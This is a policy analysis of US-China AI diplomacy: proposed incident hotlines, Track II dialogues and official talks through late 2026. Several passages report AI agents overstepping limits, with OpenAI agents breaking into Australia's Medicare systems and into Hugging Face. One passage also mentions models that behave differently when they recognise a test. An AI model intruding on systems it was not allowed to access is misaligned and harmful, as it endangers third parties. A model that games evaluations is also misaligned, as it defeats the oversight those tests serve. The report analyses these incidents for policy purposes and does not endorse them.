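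Timing would have been a bigger problem. For up to 54 days after the breach, Washington could not have filled in the form, because OpenAI had not found the incident. For the next 29 days, Washington could have filled it in only if OpenAI had passed on the details. If a 72-hour reporting rule had applied from 12 August, and Washington had forwarded the report at once, Beijing would have heard by about 15 August, 26 days before the email but still eight weeks after the breach. A faster line between the governments would have made little difference to most of that delay.

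In the Australian case, the email waited in an inbox and then took more than a week to reach the people who had to decide what to do. Xiao's contact points would have helped at this last stage, because a named official on duty would probably have read the message the same day and known whom to tell in the leadership.

Chinese defenders might also have spotted the intrusion in June. They would have seen an American company's system inside a government network, while Washington would have known nothing about it and might not have been believed when it said so. But a question from Beijing could have led Washington to ask OpenAI, which might then have found the right run within days. The victim also knew first when another OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI did not notice until well after the threat was contained, according to iTnews' *Its AI agent spent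 days hacking a company*. A channel therefore needs to carry questions as well as notices, and Qi's clarification channel seems better suited to this than a scheme in which only the responsible side sends notices.

The breach also exposes a gap in Elmgren and Koh's definition. *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (SBS News, 2026) reports that Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said nobody was believed to have accessed personal information. The event did not obviously endanger life or property enough to need a large-scale response, so it would probably not meet the definition. Yet Beijing could easily mistake an unexplained American intrusion into one of its government systems for espionage. Officials might mention such an intrusion in their regular exchanges, but it would be safer to require a prompt message whenever one country's AI agent enters the other government's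 systems without permission.

### Whether anyone would answer

The main objection to all these proposals is that China has not answered earlier hotlines. *China and the United States Begin Official AI Dialogue* (China-US Focus, June 2024) called an AI incidents hotline "of questionable value" because of problems with past crisis channels. The two countries have had a hotline between their capitals since 1998 and a defence line since 2008. Elmgren and Koh write that China did not answer American calls after the United States bombed its embassy in Belgrade in 1999, or after two military aircraft collided near Hainan in 2001. China also left the defence line unused when Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan in 2022, and when a Chinese balloon crossed the United States in 2023. Even when relations are good, setting up a call on that line requires 48 hours' notice.

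The defence line has had at least one reported success. In 2020 American officials learned that the Chinese military feared a surprise attack. General Mark Milley, the top American officer, reportedly used the line to reassure his Chinese counterpart, according to Ruhl.

IAPS's researchers reply that a narrow, civilian and regularly used line might do better, but there is little evidence from past crises that making the line civilian would help. The unanswered calls of 1999 and 2001 were made on the line between the capitals, since the defence line did not yet exist, and the reported success of 2020 was a call between generals. Civilian agencies may still be the better hosts because they know more about AI companies, but there is little reason to expect them to be more willing to answer in a crisis.

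The evidence on regular use is mixed. Godek and Elmgren's precedent is the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which the two militaries meet to discuss safety at sea. The meetings are regular, cover a narrow subject, and have continued for many years. But China's foreign ministry cancelled them after Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in 2022, and they did not resume until 2024. This history is good evidence that such a channel can recover from a political crisis, but not that it will stay open during one.

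The case for a line with a narrow scope is stronger, though it rests mostly on reasoning rather than precedent. The four failures, over the embassy bombing, the collision, the Taiwan visit and the balloon, did not test such a line. All were public confrontations in which Beijing used silence to show its anger. It might respond if an AI agent had got into a hospital network and the message contained information that China needed to remove it.

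A written notification also has an advantage over a phone call because it can be useful without a reply. IAPS now recommends a standard text template for the channel the two governments have agreed to set up. Staff in Beijing could read such a message and act on it even if their leaders refused to talk to Washington, but they would still have to believe it. When Washington said it had bombed the Belgrade embassy by mistake, Beijing did not accept the explanation. A message about a stray AI agent would be more convincing if it included details that Chinese engineers could check against their own records, such as the exact time of the intrusion and the network addresses the agent had used.

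## What participants found feasible and what governments took up

A measure such as an incident channel can be feasible in three senses: experts from both countries can agree on it, the two governments are willing to adopt it, or it would work in a crisis. The experts have agreed on several principles and the governments have since announced some similar ones, but no known crisis has tested any of them.

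| Idea | Brookings-Tsinghua experts | The two governments |
|---|---|---|
| Humans make the final decision to use nuclear weapons | Agreed by April 2024 | Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 |
| Humans oversee AI-enabled weapons | Agreed by April 2024 | Trump and Xi agreed in November 2026 that humans should be involved in military decisions, according to the US Treasury Secretary |
| AI-enabled weapons comply with the law of war | Agreed by April 2024 | No bilateral agreement announced |
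| A channel for AI incidents | Members of both teams proposed versions, but no joint design | Agreed in September 2026, details unpublished |
| A shared definition of "AI incident" | None | None |

### What the experts agreed on

Hass and Kahl wrote in their April 2024 Brookings commentary on the coming official talks that both teams thought AI-enabled weapons should comply with international law, particularly the principles of distinction (attacking only military targets) and proportionality (not launching attacks that would do civilians excessive harm relative to the military gain). The teams also agreed that such weapons should operate under "appropriate human oversight or control", and that humans must make the final decision to use nuclear weapons and be accountable for it.

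Neither side had to concede much to agree on the law of war, since both governments already accept its principles. The phrase about oversight does not specify how much oversight is appropriate, and the two glossaries differ on this.

The nuclear understanding is the most precise, but it covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. If an AI early-warning system mistook a satellite launch for a missile attack and a president who trusted it ordered retaliation, nobody would have broken the rule, because a human made the final decision. According to Wagner and Lindblad, Sun Chenghao considers a total ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic and wants the two countries to agree on red lines for its use there. Sun would also extend the existing understanding to Britain, France and Russia.

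### From Geneva to Shenzhen

Biden and Xi endorsed an official AI dialogue in November 2023, and it met once, in Geneva in May 2024. In the Brookings podcast, Hass called that meeting "shambolic" and "diplomatically unprepared". The two sides arrived with different expectations about the agenda and the outcome. Wagner and Lindblad credit the Geneva talks with producing the agreement on nuclear weapons that Biden and Xi announced six months later. Both assessments could be right, since officials may still learn from a bad first meeting which topic is worth pursuing.

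The governments then held no formal talks on AI risks for two years. When Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi agreed to resume them. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the talks would aim to keep powerful models away from non-state actors and could begin within four to eight weeks. China's announcement gave no agenda. By July officials expected the talks in September, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). Bessent discussed AI with Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York on 20 September, about 18 weeks after the Beijing summit.

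Bessent and He are also their countries' trade negotiators. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai, citing Reuters, notes that the trade teams now do most of the coordination on AI, whereas the 2024 round ran through diplomatic and scientific contacts. It attributes the change to the trade teams meeting often and having a fairly stable channel. It also predicted that the AI talks would turn towards export controls. Chip controls stayed out of the New York meeting, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026), so this prediction seems wrong so far.

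### Two accounts of the incident channel

In New York, Bessent proposed a notification system for AI incidents that could threaten national security but did not explain how it would work (Lim and Kok, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, 2026). Four days later, a New York Times reporter asked China's foreign ministry whether Beijing had agreed to the emergency hotline Bessent had described. Spokesman Guo Jiakun would not confirm it and told the reporter to ask the responsible department, according to the Chinese business outlet Yicai (*中美是否同意建立关于AI安全的紧急联络热线？*, 2026).

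On 26 September, Beijing time, after Xi's state visit to Washington, the White House published *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) and China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026). Their passages on AI, both quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are nearly identical, probably because negotiators had settled the wording together. Each announces a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits" and an agreement "to establish a bilateral communication channel" for incidents.

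The most visible difference is the name of the technology. The White House reported that both leaders had agreed to call it "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). The Chinese text uses "AI" throughout. This probably matters little in practice, because the White House uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, not only for systems that surpass humans.

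Neither text defines an incident or includes the national security threshold that Bessent had mentioned a few days earlier, so an intrusion like the Medicare breach might or might not qualify. Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is also unclear what each side would tell the other.

The Chinese text also reports, separately from the item on AI, that the two militaries will conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". Officials could therefore have two channels for an incident such as an AI-enabled drone straying across a border, and neither government has announced which one would cover it. Most of Kahl's proposals concern this kind of military incident.

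The channel was still a plan on 10 November, when Bessent spoke about it in New York, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes reported in *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) that public statements did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. By early December, neither government had announced that the channel was working.

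Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen that month. On 20 November Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the agreement would work. Bessent's description fits both a commander who approves each target and one who approves a patrol area and lets the weapon choose the targets.

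### Whether the dialogues influenced the governments

The main evidence that the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue influenced the governments is the order of events. The teams had reached their understanding on nuclear weapons by April 2024, and the two presidents announced theirs in November. Hass and Kahl wrote that the teams had worked discreetly in part to help the governments gain confidence in dealing with each other directly, but that aim is not evidence that the teams succeeded. They were also not the only source of the idea, since the Pentagon had already promised in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review to keep a human "in the loop" for decisions on nuclear use.

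The incident channel is even harder to trace to one source. Xiao's article proposing AI contact points appeared on 3 September 2026, 17 days before Bessent made the American proposal. But Ruhl had called for an AI incidents hotline in 2024, and the National Committee's digital economy group had asked for official contact points in 2025. Officials also had their own reasons. Lim and Kok mention the July hack of Hugging Face by a swarm of 700 OpenAI agents, which made calls for safety measures more urgent.

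Better evidence of influence would be an official crediting a Track II paper with the idea, or a government text repeating a distinctive detail from one. No official has publicly given such credit, and the September texts include neither Xiao's contact points nor the five fields of Qi's form. Private influence is plausible, since Brookings and CISS sent reports to both governments and the American team includes former officials who know whom to contact in government. But outsiders cannot check this, and for now the evidence supports only the claim that the dialogues discussed the same topics before the governments did.

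### Kimmel's survey

Before the September summit, Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat and a fellow at the research institute GovAI, asked two groups to score twelve possible topics for an official dialogue. One group was seven former US officials who had taken part in official talks with China under Obama, Trump or Biden, and the other was six people involved in Track II work on AI safety. They scored each topic from 1 to 5 for feasibility, meaning the chance that a government dialogue would make meaningful progress on it, and again for value, meaning its importance for reducing serious risks from advanced AI.

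Both groups thought cooperation on the topics was valuable, but the former officials gave only two topics better than even odds of productive talks: nuclear risk, and using new AI models to find and fix flaws in open-source software. The Track II group was more hopeful on nearly every topic and thought the topics were more urgent.

When Kimmel combined feasibility and value, four topics led:

- the risk that AI models will help people make chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons
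- biosecurity controls on models
- risks from non-state actors
- renewed talks on nuclear risk

Kimmel argues that experts can discuss the first three in technical terms and that the two governments' interests in them generally align. This fits the shift in the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue from weapons to shared threats.

The sample is too small to support fine distinctions. If one former official had given a topic a 4 instead of a 2, the group's average would have risen by almost 0.3 points. Kimmel also found the participants through personal contacts and referrals, so they may share Kimmel's outlook. All the officials had served the American government, so the survey does not show what their Chinese counterparts think is feasible.

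The difference between the groups is still believable, but it has several possible explanations. The former officials may be more pessimistic because they have watched talks collapse, or because they know less about where technical cooperation is possible. People who doubt that talks can work are also less likely to attend Track II meetings. The survey can't distinguish between these explanations.

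### What participants think progress requires

Hass said that seven years in the dialogue had taught him to expect "very jagged" progress, in which several meetings seem to achieve nothing and then one achieves a lot. He expects the official talks to progress the same way and wants officials to align their agendas before they meet, which they failed to do in 2024. If he is right, one poor meeting is weak evidence that a dialogue has failed. But failure is also hard to recognise, because a failing dialogue looks the same for the first few rounds.

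Edelman said the dialogue rests on "mutual interest" rather than trust, and compared it to American talks with the Soviet Union during the Cold War. Edelman was struck that Chinese participants now say technology is moving too fast for their government to keep up, a complaint also common in Washington.

Xiao considers the main obstacles "less technical than political", since scientists and Track II groups are already discussing many of the technical questions. Xiao criticises Washington for wanting to discuss shared risks while expanding sanctions and export controls, and Beijing for not publicly setting out an agenda, which leaves the United States to shape much of the discussion.

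Xiao also reports that researchers worry that taking part in a good-faith technical discussion could make later travel or academic exchanges harder, or cause political and regulatory trouble for their employers. If so, the experts with the most to lose will stay away, probably including employees of leading AI companies, whose knowledge the dialogues most need. Xiao suggests meeting online or in third countries, though that protects people only if their governments tolerate the meetings.

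Wagner and Lindblad's collection of Chinese views from May 2026 includes a more explicit set of conditions. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University wants cooperation to meet three of them:

- **Reciprocity.** Both sides would share information on matters such as incident reporting and model evaluation. China would not accept a passive place in a framework that the United States had defined alone.
- **Bounded scope.** The talks would cover high-risk issues such as cyberattacks, loss of control and nuclear command. Governments would not use AI security as a reason to restrict civilian AI, open-source models or scientific exchange.
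- **Openness.** A few technological powers would not make the rules for everyone, and developing countries would have a say.

Reciprocity will be hard to achieve while Beijing publishes no agenda. Openness conflicts with the American position. Stan reports that Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House's science and technology office, wrote after the September summit that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". An incident channel might avoid this dispute, because two countries can warn each other without making rules for anyone else.

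American experts at a Brookings event in October also preferred modest steps, according to China Daily. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment suggested technical exchanges on how to contain AI models and how to test models that behave differently when they recognise a test. Each country could use what it learned without promising to limit its own AI. James Andrew Lewis, who has negotiated with China, said arms control was not a suitable framework because the two sides see the risks differently and lack the data negotiators would need.

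### The case against talking

Some American critics think talks help Beijing by using up time. As Kimmel presents their argument, China has little incentive to concede anything, and long negotiations prolong a status quo that suits it. Kimmel considers this a fair point but replies that some risks threaten both countries, and that talks on those risks need not delay anything else. Export controls can stay in the economic talks, and Washington can prepare its own defences on matters where the two sides will never agree.

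Kimmel's reply works only if Washington keeps the subjects separate, and one of Xiao's proposals would make that harder. Xiao asks both governments to avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions immediately before a dialogue. If Washington agreed, each planned meeting could delay a restriction, which is what the critics are concerned about. A pause of a week or two would do little harm, but if meetings were frequent, the pauses could add up to a long delay.

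According to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026), former American officials also argue that the talks give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. This reasonably answers the claim that only Beijing benefits. But China can learn about the United States in the same meetings, so the advantage depends on which side reveals more.

Another criticism is specific to Track II. Hass has met sceptics inside and outside government who doubt that people without official posts can advance these discussions. Edelman replied that Track II can never claim more access than official talks and should instead contribute better ideas. That division of labour is sensible, but the ideas still have to reach people who can use them. Kimmel concludes that AI safety experts need to adapt their message to policymakers worn down by years of difficult talks, and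 that governments should keep in closer touch with the Track II meetings. Concordia AI now counts 12 such meetings between China and the West.

Kimmel also suggests that Washington ask for public comments on the AI agenda, as it did for the US-China Board of Trade. Companies and scientists could then submit ideas without waiting to be invited to a dialogue. Lim and Kok note that the proposed alert system still does not involve the private sector, although companies will often be the first to know about an incident.

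### Whether the channel would work in a crisis

Sun told Lim and Kok that the channel does not require the two countries to trust each other first, because it rests on "shared vulnerabilities". Manoj Harjani, a researcher at the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore, agreed that both countries could easily set it up but questioned whether they would use it effectively. Harjani's doubt is reasonable given how earlier hotlines fared. Shared vulnerability gives both governments a reason to build the channel, but in a crisis one may suspect the other of causing the damage.

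Kimmel gives the example of a 2015 agreement that failed in practice, in which Obama and Xi promised that neither government would knowingly support hacking to steal trade secrets for the benefit of its companies. Kimmel calls the agreement short-lived and unenforceable, in part because it depended on intent and neither side trusted the other to judge that. The incident channel could have the same problem if it is used mainly to assure the other side that an attack was an accident.

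At the October event, Kyle Chan proposed beginning with "selective sharing" of limited information about incidents, some of it already public. This would be an easy way to test the channel between the two governments. Washington could send Beijing a message about the Hugging Face hack, which newspapers have covered at length, and see who answers, how quickly, and with what questions. If nobody replied, there would be little reason to rely on the channel in an emergency, though a prompt reply would not prove that anyone would answer during a confrontation over Taiwan.
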